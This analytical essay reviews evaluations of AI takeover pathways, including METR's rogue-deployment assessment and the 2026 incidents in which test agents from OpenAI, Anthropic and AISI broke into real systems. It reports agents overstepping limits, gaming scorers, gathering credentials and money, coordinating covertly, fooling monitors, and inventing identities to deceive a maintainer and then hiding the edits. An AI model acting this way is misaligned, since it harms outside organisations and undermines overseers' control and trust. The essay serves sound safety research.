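Poor results with novices are less reassuring than they seem, because an AI with money could hire trained technicians and hide the purpose of their work. Good results with experts, however, overstate the danger, because an AI that used unsuspecting contractors would have nobody to check its overall plan. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 made order-of-magnitude scaling errors and gave doses that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught such errors more often, while others carried them forward.

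Later results show the same gap between ideas and execution. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's results from an exercise in which experts produced reports with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, but no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Musheno describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers used specialised biological models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 produced working viruses. Musheno finds it hard to believe that rogue agents will soon manufacture biological weapons, because they would need experts, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. That seems right for an agent with no human help, but less certain for one that can pay for the experts, synthesis and screening.

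One kind of test is relevant to both terrorists and rogue AIs, because either would probably have to order DNA from companies that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Anthropic tests whether a model can design DNA fragments that pass the screening and still assemble correctly. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. But Anthropic plans to retire the test because it doubts that a high score means the designs would work.

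To test the rest of the pathway, evaluators could give an agent a budget and ask it to hire contract laboratories, which had agreed to take part, to make a harmless organism. The agent would have to write instructions, choose suppliers, answer their questions and notice mistakes in their work. This would test many more of the skills an AI acting alone would need than another set of virology questions would.

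### Robots, electricity and chips

The last item on RAND's list, operating without human support, matters more for extinction than for takeover. An AI that killed most people would lose the workers who keep it running, so the AI in *AI 2027* waits to do so until it has a robot economy.

The first difficulty would be electricity. A gas-fired power station needs a working pipeline, and the pipeline needs crews to maintain it. Solar panels and batteries would last longer, but somebody would still have to replace faulty parts. Chips also fail. If 10% of the remaining working chips failed each year and nobody made more, about 35% would be left after ten years. Making more would require a chip factory, along with the mines, chemical plants and machine makers that supply it.

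The AI wouldn't need to keep all of modern industry going. It could shut down most of its copies, save spare chips and run only what it needed to direct the rebuilding. Its chances would then depend on how many capable robots existed when human labour disappeared, and whether those robots could repair and build one another. A million robots that can maintain a power station and a robot factory might be enough, but a few thousand that need a technician every week would not be.

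Robotics tests cover a small part of this. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says the models made "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Both skills would help an AI build and run machines. But manufacturing a device without people is much harder than designing one, and a model that controls one robot well may still be unable to keep a factory supplied.

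A model's score cannot show whether it could operate without people, because that depends on the machines people have already built. A model that would be helpless in a world with few robots could be self-sufficient if companies had automated their mines, factories and power stations. Evaluators could measure how much AI still depends on people by sealing a datacentre and its power supply for six months, leaving AI-controlled robots to maintain them, and recording every time a person had to go in.

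## Unauthorised operation inside AI companies and real breakouts from tests

An AI that runs on its developer's computers already has electricity, chips and people to maintain them. It could start a rogue deployment, which METR defines as a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, an agent running an experiment for an engineer might also start a job that nobody requested and use it to run more agents.

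Operating without authorisation inside an AI company takes fewer abilities than escaping, because the AI can use what the company already provides. At technology companies, agents often have all the permissions of the employee they assist, including permission to start cloud jobs, according to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. An agent also may not need access to its weights if it can send requests to a model that the company is already running. It would then avoid an obstacle at Anthropic and OpenAI, which require two people to approve access to the weights. Employees' trust also helps the agent, because they expect agents to start jobs and change code all day.

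Staying undetected is harder, because the developer owns the machines, keeps logs and billing records of what runs on them, and can read what the agents write.

### An evaluation built around a pathway

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses how far agents could progress along this pathway. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR assessed whole companies rather than single models at release, which suits this pathway because a model can start a rogue deployment before its public release, and its chances of success depend on the company's security as well as its own skill.

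METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. These correspond to the capability, propensity and deployment environment that Bengio and colleagues list as conditions for loss of control.

To study agents' means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's infrastructure. Agents could finish some software projects that take people weeks, but they judged strategies poorly. According to 80,000 Hours, a METR researcher wrote 16 strategies that would defeat Anthropic's monitoring and 16 that would not, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. But with only 32 strategies, a model that got half right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 34% to 66%.

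To assess motive, METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations of misalignment, and relied more on what agents had done during their work and in its own tests. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports 44 documented incidents. METR rated incidents by how far the agent knowingly overstepped its instructions and how much it did to avoid detection. In one case, the task required Claude Opus 4.6 to use a particular older model, but the account had run out of credit. The agent noted that the scorer checked only the results, and went online to find a free model to use instead.

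METR concluded that agents routinely deceived or overreached when a task was hard, but it knew of no agent outside artificial scenarios that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. The most likely motive for a rogue deployment in early 2026 was therefore an agent's need for more computing power to finish its task.

The evidence on opportunity came partly from David Rein, the METR researcher who wrote the 32 strategies. He spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile Claude, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, though Anthropic fixed one weakness within a day of its discovery. But Rein could plan in private, and METR thinks the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also read his notes. The companies' best models could not reason at length without writing their reasoning down. This is less reassuring now than it was in March, because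 AISI has found that newer models can do much more without written steps.

### How METR graded robustness

A rogue deployment is robust if people cannot easily find it or shut it down. METR's conclusions distinguish three levels of opposition:

| What the agents would have to withstand | METR's judgement for February–March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Casual oversight by the employee whose access they use | Plausible at all four companies |
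| An active investigation by the company, with a deployment of significant scale | Beyond the agents' ability |
| A high-priority effort by the company to shut the deployment down | Beyond the agents' ability |

Rein found that the lowest level was possible at Anthropic, in the form of an unmonitored setup with enough computing power to run about one copy of a frontier model. An agent with this setup might be able to plant flaws that made later sabotage easier. But Rein expected Anthropic to catch a hostile Claude within days, or weeks at most, and then find and undo most of the damage.

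The two higher levels require an agent to do many things without a serious mistake. It has to keep its access working, set up backups, communicate with them discreetly, and leave records that look consistent to investigators. The agents METR studied made obvious errors, such as disguising commands in ways that made them more conspicuous. These errors are good evidence about those models, but developers are trying hard to fix poor judgement. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

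For that reason, METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026, but it does not appear to have published one by early December. The public assessment is therefore almost nine months old. At the growth rate given earlier, the tasks that models can finish would have become about five times as long in that time.

### What the assessment left out

METR's first Frontier Risk Report covers agents that intentionally cause harm within an AI company, according to METR's summary, which Backlist reproduces in *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR assessed whether agents could start and defend a rogue deployment, but didn't assess any later steps towards takeover. An evaluator would need a separate argument to show that agents with a secure rogue deployment could gain power over people outside the company.

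METR acknowledged limits in its process. A company could leave at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information, and METR would not have disclosed that it had left. Companies could also redact that information, and METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly to protect its working relationships. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report.

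These limits hardly affect the finding that small rogue deployments were plausible, since a company would have little reason to hide evidence of good defences. They matter more for the reassuring findings, because a fifth company with worse security could have joined and then left without readers knowing.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested a developer's defences much more harshly than METR's exercise did, and it followed weeks of related events. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the first message between agents to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note on an internal software server asking others for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. On 26 June, they gained administrator control of the server, and one created a permanent account there.

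Staff noticed some of this. An internal team saw agents using the message board in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an evaluation that was using the server in this way, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After the server failed on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it and wiped the messages. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new message board by the next day.

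The agents then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. They combined these with previously unknown flaws to run code on 41 of the company's production machines and download four private code repositories. In a forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Hugging Face locked the last agents out on 13 July.

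The next events were closer to the pathway METR had studied. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that agents in a separate run, which had taken no part in the attack, found keys the earlier agents had left behind and used them to gain administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster. OpenAI detected this on 19 July, and only then discovered that its own models had attacked Hugging Face.

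Whether this was a rogue deployment is debatable. OpenAI had launched the agents and knew they were running, but it had not permitted them to communicate, reach the internet or take over servers. More importantly, the agents did not keep themselves running. Early on 12 July, most of those on the message board, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR's investigators think an outside process probably killed them. The attack then slowed, and nothing suggests that the group could have restarted its members somewhere else. Later agents did, however, inherit keys and methods from those that had stopped.

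The group also did little to hide from people. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents disguised some of their actions, but their stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer. Agents often reasoned about evading automated security checks but rarely about evading humans.

However, no agent told a human what was happening, and METR found only three to six that considered doing so. If about 1,200 agents had decided independently, zero reports would imply, with 95% confidence, a reporting rate below about 0.25%. But they did not decide independently, and some saw no way to contact anyone, though a developer could easily provide one. Still, the case does not support the hope that a large group of agents will expose itself.

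The incident is consistent with METR's conclusion that agents could not withstand a determined investigation, since OpenAI began shutting down the runs once it understood the problem. But that was almost ten weeks after the first message, and METR's two higher levels of robustness assume that the company is looking. OpenAI had systems that monitor models' written reasoning but was not running them on these evaluations. It estimates that the current version of these systems would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

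Platformer quotes Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2022 takeover account and helped lead METR's investigation, as calling the incident "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She is thinking of a takeover in which agents first take over the AI company itself. She argues that the agents had advanced so far in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness that another jump of the same size could lead them to try hard to maintain a covert rogue deployment.

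Cotra is right that the agents went further than most people expected. It is harder to judge how much further they would have had to go, because the missing steps may be the most difficult. The agents would have had to hide from people who were searching for them, keep operating after their runs ended, and pursue a goal that lasted beyond a test. METR's investigation cannot settle this. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July, at OpenAI's request, and left out the week in which agents took control of part of OpenAI's infrastructure. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of that week.

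### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. In each test, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the model connected to the internet. Anthropic described three cases in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and added a fourth that September in its alignment assessment (Anthropic, 2026).

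Four models were involved, and they behaved quite differently:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
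- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it realised that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic found no coordination, no attempt to conceal evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task. None of the three models in the July account copied itself out, but Mythos 5 tried to obtain resources. It needed a phone number to register an email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use payment credentials to buy a number. These attempts failed, and it eventually found a free email service that did not require one.

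In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had reasonably believed that everything they encountered was simulated, but it has since changed its view. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its run, one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had said so in only about 1% of its steps.

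Anthropic also added signs that the internet was real and reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the malicious package. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often. Only an explicit statement that the system was live stopped it from uploading the package by that route every time. A reminder to stay within the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

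Anthropic calls these two problems biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the model has no apparent plan to do so. A new monitor that reads models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor, too, to conclude that everything was simulated.

Anthropic eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. But it first filtered them for signs of internet access, so the search might have missed a rogue deployment that stayed inside the company's own network. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

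### The UK institute's incident

The clearest case of an agent deceiving people comes from the July 2026 hacking test after which AISI paused its riskiest tests. The institute listed 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to AISI, in the most serious sequence an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

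The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm. But it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on a person being careful.

### Which steps of a takeover happened

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
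| Breaking out of the test environment | Yes, through unknown flaws | Not needed, since the internet was open by mistake | Not needed, since testers allowed internet access |
| Entering outside systems | Yes | Yes | Tried, but the most serious attempts failed |
| Obtaining resources | Credentials and outside computers | Credentials, but no money | Accounts under false identities |
| Copying its own weights | None reported | None reported | None reported |
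| Keeping access | Yes, and later agents inherited it | None reported | Later agents reused accounts |
| Coordination | About 1,200 agents | No | A little |
| Hiding from people | Rarely | No | Yes |
| Long-term aim beyond the task | None reported | None found | None reported |

No single case includes every step that an escape or a lasting rogue deployment would need. The OpenAI agents were numerous and had access but made little effort to deceive people, whereas the AISI agent deceived people but had little help. The same model family was involved in both the Anthropic and AISI cases, so a future agent could plausibly combine more of these behaviours. The problem is evidently not limited to one developer's training, since Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and *The Indian Express* reported in August and September.

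### Whether takeover accounts foresaw the cause

Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI all conclude that the agents were trying to finish their tasks. Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. Many of the tasks were impossible or looked impossible. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt gave the agent the impression that no permitted solution existed. Agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt was not the whole cause.

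Most takeover accounts describe an AI unlike Mythos 5. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* and Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares' book have lasting aims and wait for the right moment. *Catastrophic sabotage* lists letting opportunities pass as part of the required skill. Mythos 5 took more than 1,300 actions to get one package online, many of them failed attempts to register an email address.

Cotra's 2022 account comes closer, because it starts with a company that rewards a model for results, which teaches it to deceive. METR's report comes closest, because two months before OpenAI's disclosure it described agents that overreach to complete hard tasks. But the report focuses on intentional harm, which doesn't fit well with a model that keeps writing that nothing around it is real.

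The cause affects how dangerous the behaviour is. An agent that is only trying to pass a test has no reason to keep power once the test is over, and some of OpenAI's agents knowingly ruined their own chances in order to help the others. Both cases are very different from the self-preservation in most of the stories. But access, credentials and computing power are useful for almost any task, and OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered these resources for the group. Developers also want agents to take on longer jobs, and an agent that runs a business for a year would have reason to keep whatever helped it throughout that year.

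It also affects which tests would give a warning. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment this severe, partly because the company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Anthropic has now built one. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

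The newer models caused harm only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true in this test. The 30% figure therefore doesn't measure what they would do if they mistook a real system for a simulation. To test that, evaluators would need a real system whose owner had agreed to the attack, and they would have to give the models enough evidence for a careful agent to recognise that the system was real.

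## Audits of which capabilities are tested and how well

Several researchers have surveyed many evaluations at once to find out which dangers they cover and how reliable the results are. Four of these audits are relevant to takeover. One examined the quality of published studies, another the topics of benchmark questions, a third the events that evaluators record, and the fourth the latest scores on a list of capabilities.

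### The quality of the evidence

Uuk and colleagues began with six discussions of how people could lose control of AI, including Cotra's, and drew eight properties from them:

- agency, the ability to pursue goals autonomously;
- autonomous replication;
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that works in training but is wrong elsewhere;
- persuasion;
- reward hacking;
- self-preservation, or resisting shutdown;
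- situational awareness;
- strategic deception.

They then chose 19 studies of these properties and rated each for construct, content and external validity. One of them, by Needham and colleagues, tested whether models can recognise an evaluation, and it illustrates how the three differ. Its construct validity is in doubt because a model may recognise a public benchmark from its training data rather than through awareness of its situation. Its content validity is limited because situational awareness also includes knowing facts about oneself and acting on them. Its external validity is uncertain because a model that recognises a famous benchmark may not recognise a test disguised as ordinary office work.

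Three of the researchers independently scored every study on each kind of validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority determined each score. If a study had any "insufficient" score, its evidence was labeled "speculative". If it had none and at least two scores were "reasonable", the evidence was labeled "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on what the study had found. Otherwise, it was labeled "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible". These labels describe the strength and direction of the evidence, so "weakly plausible" does not mean unlikely.

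No property came out as highly plausible. Six were weakly plausible, autonomous replication was speculative and situational awareness was weakly implausible.

Uuk and colleagues chose their label for replication because their two studies disagreed, though it suggests that nobody had decent evidence. They counted one of the Fudan University studies as weak evidence in favour and RepliBench as weak evidence against. Both could be right, since the two tests set different tasks.

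The label is also fragile, because a harsher score for one study would have made the overall evidence of danger look stronger. The scoring guide lists testing replication through isolated subtasks as an example of insufficient content validity, which fairly describes RepliBench, and one of the three raters did score it as insufficient. If a second had agreed, RepliBench's result would have become speculative, leaving the Fudan study uncontested, and the rules would have raised replication to weakly plausible.

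The verdict on situational awareness depends heavily on Google DeepMind's study, the only one to get two scores of "reasonable" for any property. Models did badly on its tests. Situational awareness is the only property whose verdict changes direction under more lenient scoring.

More importantly, the verdict is based on old evidence. Uuk and colleagues published in October 2026, but they stopped looking for studies in August 2025 and assessed models released up to mid-2025. Google has since seen Gemini models correctly recognise tests, so "weakly implausible" would be a poor description of current models.

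The ratings do little to distinguish good studies from bad ones. The raters chose the middle score 79% of the time. For external validity, 24 of the 25 final scores were "proceed with caution" and the other was "insufficient" (there are 25 because some studies covered more than one property). These scores are good evidence of a weakness across the field, but they give an evaluator little help in choosing which studies to copy.

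### Benchmarks with no relevant questions

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) asked whether the benchmarks that developers commonly report cover the dangers that European regulators care about. They took 13 capabilities and nine propensities from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. They then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into these categories. Its choices agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions.

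Most of the questions were about factual accuracy, reliability or social bias. Only five concerned autonomy, and none tested evading human oversight, self-replication, automated AI research or collusion between AI systems. Prandi and colleagues assigned 844 questions, or 0.4% of the total, to loss of control. Of these, 813 counted as tests of "misalignment" but were mostly exam questions about ethical theories, leaving 31 on other aspects of loss of control.

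No one would expect to find a replication test in these general question sets, because multiple-choice questions can't show whether an agent can copy itself. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks, which come closest to testing AI research, and SecureBio, a biology benchmark that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported using. The omission of SecureBio may help explain why they found only 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

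They reply that they wanted to compare what the rules require with what companies publicly offer as evidence. Companies do commission specialised tests from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, but these are often confidential and are not part of any standard public system. This is a reasonable point about compliance, but it does not support their broader claim that there are "no established methods" for detecting these capabilities, since the UK AI Security Institute had already published RepliBench.

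### What evaluators record

A test on the right subject can still leave out information needed to interpret its results. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) reviewed 102 agent evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026 to see whether they could be used to estimate how often agents exceed their permissions.

Bouke treats a run as a series of attempts. On each attempt, the agent may complete its task within its permissions, stop safely (for example by reporting that the task is impossible), or "escape" by doing something outside its permitted scope. Any of these ends the run. Otherwise the agent tries again until it has used up its allowance. If the chances stay constant, the probability of an escape within *K* attempts is:

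*F*(*K*) = (*e*/*h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*]

Here *e* is the chance of an escape on each attempt and *h* is the chance that the run ends in any of the three ways. Suppose the task is impossible and the agent has a 1% chance of escaping on each attempt. If it also has a 4% chance of stopping safely, its total chance of escaping never exceeds 20%, however long it runs. If it never stops safely, its chance of escaping reaches about 87% after 200 attempts and keeps rising. After ten attempts, the two agents' chances are still close, at 8% and 10%, so an evaluator who ran a short test and recorded only escapes could easily miss the difference.

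The chance of an escape also depends on whether the agent tries something forbidden and whether its environment lets it succeed. In one experiment Bouke cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs but carried them out in 41%. If the environment had blocked nothing, the same behaviour would have succeeded in twice as many runs and made the model look more dangerous.

Few evaluations record enough to separate these things:

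| What the evaluation does | Number out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Records an out-of-scope effect or a breach of the task's specification | 87 |
| Records safe stopping as an outcome in its own right | 26 |
| Records both | 20 |
| Distinguishes blocked attempts from successful ones, at least partly | 23 |
| Fails to separate running out of attempts from ordinary failure | 79 |
| Has several agents acting | 15 |

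The 79 matter because an agent cut off after 20 steps might have escaped on the 21st, and counting the run as a failure ignores that possibility. No evaluation was published with everything needed to estimate all the rates.

The count of 87 is generous, because it puts an agent that games a software test in the same category as one that breaks into another company. The coding also involved a lot of judgement. When a second person recoded 30 of the evaluations, the two coders agreed 87% of the time on whether an evaluation recorded safe stopping, but only half the time on what the evaluation counted as one attempt. Bouke then resolved the doubtful cases in each direction. The number of evaluations that record both outcomes stayed between 19 and 27, so the main finding is fairly robust.

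Bouke's review is mostly about propensity and containment. An evaluation that met all its standards would provide good evidence of how often an agent leaves its permitted scope, but no evidence of whether the agent could win over a government or speed up AI research.

### From scores to scenarios

TakeOverBench is the most direct attempt to connect benchmark scores with takeover. The Existential Risk Observatory and PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, launched the website in January 2026. They matched public benchmarks to the dangerous capabilities listed by Shevlane and colleagues, wrote four takeover scenarios, and named the capabilities each requires. They claim that scenarios like these become possible once AIs have the required capabilities.

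That claim holds only if the lists are complete, and they have large gaps. Nearly every published takeover account requires concealment, and Shevlane and colleagues included deception, but the website's home page leaves it out and its benchmark page has no test for it. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over by self-improving* scenario requires only skill at AI development, although its summary also mentions autonomy, resources and influence. Bostrom's view that self-improvement brings the other abilities would support this, but the AI would still need them before it could take over, and it would have to avoid being stopped in the meantime. TakeOverBench's *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding* scenario cites research on secret messages between agents but includes no measure of coordination.

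Some of the benchmarks are also weak substitutes for the capabilities they are meant to measure. TakeOverBench's *Political strategy* page uses ForecastBench, which tests how accurately models predict real events. According to the page, this does not directly measure political strategy, but there were few alternatives. Predicting an election is useful to a strategist, but a model that can predict one may be unable to win it. Even as a measure of forecasting, the score is hard to interpret, because the best results come from runs labelled "with crowd forecast". OpenAI's o3 scored 20% in a run with that label and 8% in a similar run without it.

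By April 2026, many of the scores on TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* page were out of date. Those for replication, persuasion and chemical weapons came from models that were 13 months old. The newest model with a RepliBench score was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 68%. This is partly the fault of evaluators who don't rerun their tests. Otto (2026), in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, complains that nobody had run RepliBench for almost a year. The website helpfully displays the age of each score.

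The website's treatment of time horizons shows how arbitrary a percentage can be. At first, a score of 100% meant a horizon of eight hours. Thomas Kwa of METR objected that this was too low and said METR's working figure was 40 hours, which Kwa later called an initial guess at a warning level. A week later, the website switched to 40 hours, which cut every score on that measure to a fifth of its former value. In April it showed Claude Opus 4.5 at 12%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February with a horizon of almost 12 hours, would have scored 30%, and the models that could do a working week's tasks by November would score close to 100%.

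Otto accepts that 100% does not mean takeover, because nobody knows what level of capability would be enough. But without knowing that level, nobody can use the percentages to tell how far away a takeover is, which is the question in the launch announcement.

### How the starting list changes the answer

Three of the audits sort evaluations by capability, so it is possible to compare them with the requirements of the published takeover accounts:

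| Capability | Uuk and colleagues | Prandi and colleagues | TakeOverBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Not listed | Not listed | Part of replication |
| Replication and persistence | Two conflicting studies | No questions | One benchmark, with old scores |
| Coordination | Not listed | No questions | Not listed |
| Concealment | Weak evidence | No questions on evading oversight | No benchmark |
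| AI research | Not listed | No questions | One benchmark |
| Hacking | Not listed | 31 questions | One benchmark |
| Persuasion | Weak evidence | 642 questions | One benchmark, with old scores |
| Strategy | Partly, under agency | 851 questions on planning | Planning, and forecasting as a substitute |
| Physical force | Not listed | 277 questions on controlling machines | Tests of knowledge about weapons |

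All three audits suggest that the evidence on replication is poor, though for different reasons. There is also little evidence on coordination. Prandi and colleagues looked for questions on collusion and found none, while the other two audits didn't look for them. Bouke found that only about 15% of evaluations involved several agents.

For other capabilities, an audit's findings depend mostly on which list of capabilities it uses. Prandi and colleagues treat automated AI research as a complete gap, while TakeOverBench includes a benchmark for it. Uuk and colleagues leave it out, although one of their sources, Cotra's scenario, describes copies of the AI doing research on better versions of themselves. They also don't cover tests of hacking, which developers test more thoroughly than almost anything else. Only four of their eight properties (replication, persuasion, situational awareness and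 deception) clearly match one of the nine capabilities listed by Shevlane and colleagues.

The type of test also affects the result. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* found that safety benchmarks for agents reach contradictory conclusions because they differ in which risks they measure and how. The same is true of these audits. One capability can have hundreds of written questions but no realistic test, while another can have one very good test that barely affects a count of questions.

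No such list would reveal the gap in testing combinations of capabilities. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that most studies test each property largely in isolation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that capabilities may interact in ways that nobody yet understands well.

### Whether realistic tests are possible

Uuk and colleagues suggest that responsible researchers cannot achieve high external validity when testing for the most dangerous properties. If that is right, regulators who wait for strong evidence of loss of control will never get it, so they should not demand the same standard of proof as they do for simpler risks.

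Their suggestion is convincing for a full escape, since a completely realistic test would be an escape, but it explains less of the poor ratings than it seems to. The scoring criteria for external validity include several safe practices, such as testing models from different families, varying the prompts, and checking whether models notice the test. One self-preservation study relied mainly on a single model family. A persuasion trial lost marks partly because its participants were too similar, which a larger budget could fix. Researchers could do much better on most of the eight properties before testing became irresponsible.

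If a test is too artificial to prove that a model is dangerous, a model's failure on it is also weak evidence of safety. Uuk and colleagues accept this for replication and deception, where they say weak evidence should lead to more testing rather than dismissal. A developer who relies on a low score to release a model should have to meet the same standard.

Accidents can provide realistic evidence that no responsible researcher would create on purpose. Nearly all the serious breakouts from tests happened after Uuk and colleagues stopped collecting studies, and these breakouts involved real companies, credentials and defenders. Uuk and colleagues recommend more incident reporting, but warn that people might fail to detect the worst incidents or recover from them.

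Existing reports also lack useful details. For nine of the 22 incidents that Bouke reviewed, it was unclear whether the agent could have finished its task within its permissions, and for five, there was no record of whether it tried to stop. Anthropic's account of the early Claude Opus 4.6 that could not abort its task is more useful because it records that the model tried to give up seven more times. Without that detail, the model would have seemed to be refusing to stop. The reports also omit how many forbidden attempts failed before one succeeded, so they show that a breakout can happen under real conditions but can't be used to estimate how often.

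## Where thresholds are set and what reasons are given

A test score changes what a developer does only if someone has decided what score is too high. The large AI companies publish these decisions in safety frameworks, which pair capability thresholds with the safeguards each one should trigger. A threshold follows from a model of takeover if it is precise enough to test, the company names the pathway to takeover that the threshold guards against, and someone has given an argument linking a test score to the threshold, with a safety margin.

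The margin is necessary because models keep improving while people test them and build safeguards. Suppose models become dangerous at a certain time horizon, and horizons double every 3.6 months. If the safeguards take six months to build, horizons will grow about 3.2-fold during that time, so the company has to start work when it measures a horizon about one third as long as the dangerous one. If it tests only twice a year, it may take another six months to notice that horizons have grown, so it needs a margin of about tenfold.

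### The replication threshold that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability that ARC Evals was testing at the time. A model that reached it would automatically need the stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing and faster preparation but no longer require the safeguards.

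The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change. The company had originally wanted some threshold in place while it developed a better sense of the threats, and it had come to believe that replication at the level it first chose did not call for ASL-3. The original level therefore did not come from a threat model. The changelog also gives no argument for the new view. Anthropic could have made one by estimating how many agents would survive at that level, what they would earn and how quickly people would find them, all of which METR's rogue replication model discusses.

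Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set the checkpoint at the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Evaluators can test for this ability, but the checkpoint, like METR's 20-hour bound, has no clear connection to replication. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was already longer than that two-to-eight-hour range. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated research, but none for replication.

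The 2024 revision also removed the first policy's requirement for a safety margin, a sixfold scaling buffer between the models Anthropic tested and the dangerous level. Anthropic (2026), in its history of the policy, admits that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer and had relied on rough predictions instead. It dropped the requirement because the science of evaluations was too immature to establish how large a buffer should be. That describes the science fairly, but uncertainty about the right margin is usually a reason to choose a large one.

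### How the AI research threshold changed

In the same revision, Anthropic added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. It gave two reasons. Such models could cause rapid, unpredictable progress that outpaces the company's ability to evaluate new risks, and they might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields. Anthropic has since reworded the threshold several times:

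| Version | Level | Stated reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: automating an entry-level researcher, and dramatically accelerating AI progress | To separate abilities that call for different safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Part of a complete rewrite |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same doubling, now explicitly of progress in overall capabilities | Some readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity |
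| 3.4, July 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff, or a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to automation | To settle what happens if AI only offsets a slowdown |

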